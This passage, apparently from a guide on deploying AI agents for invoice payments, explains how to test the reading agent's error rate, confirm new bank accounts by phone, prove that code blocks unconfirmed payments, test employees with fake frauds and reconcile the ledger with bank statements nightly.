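| The approval rules are what the company wants | Human review | Only people in the company can decide this |

To show that the reading agent gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 amounts wrong, the company needs to test it on about 3,000 representative invoices, or 15 days' worth, without an error. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the agent would misread about one invoice every five days, and the approver, who has the original invoice on screen, could catch it. The company needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the language model or the prompt.

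An average error rate is little help in checking bank accounts, because a fraudster chooses what to send. When an invoice names a new account, an employee should phone the supplier on a number already on file. If there are four such invoices a day and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls take an hour. Calling about all 200 invoices would take 50 hours, and hurried employees would probably miss more frauds.

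Proof can then ensure that nobody bypasses the phone call. Ordinary code refuses payments to any account that an employee has not confirmed, and the company proves that no order of events gets around the refusal. Since employees can still be fooled, the company tests them with fake requests. If they catch all 30 fakes, their miss rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. With two real attempts a year and a loss of 5,000 for each success, the expected loss is at most about

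2 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 1,000 a year.

The estimate is reliable only if the fakes are as convincing as real frauds. It also depends on the proof, because the employees' miss rate would be irrelevant if a fraudster could reach the bank without the phone call.

The proof of the daily limit covers payments recorded in the company's ledger, much as the robot's proof covered rubbish recorded on its map. A program should therefore compare the ledger with the bank's statement every night. If they differ, the agents should stop paying until someone finds out why.
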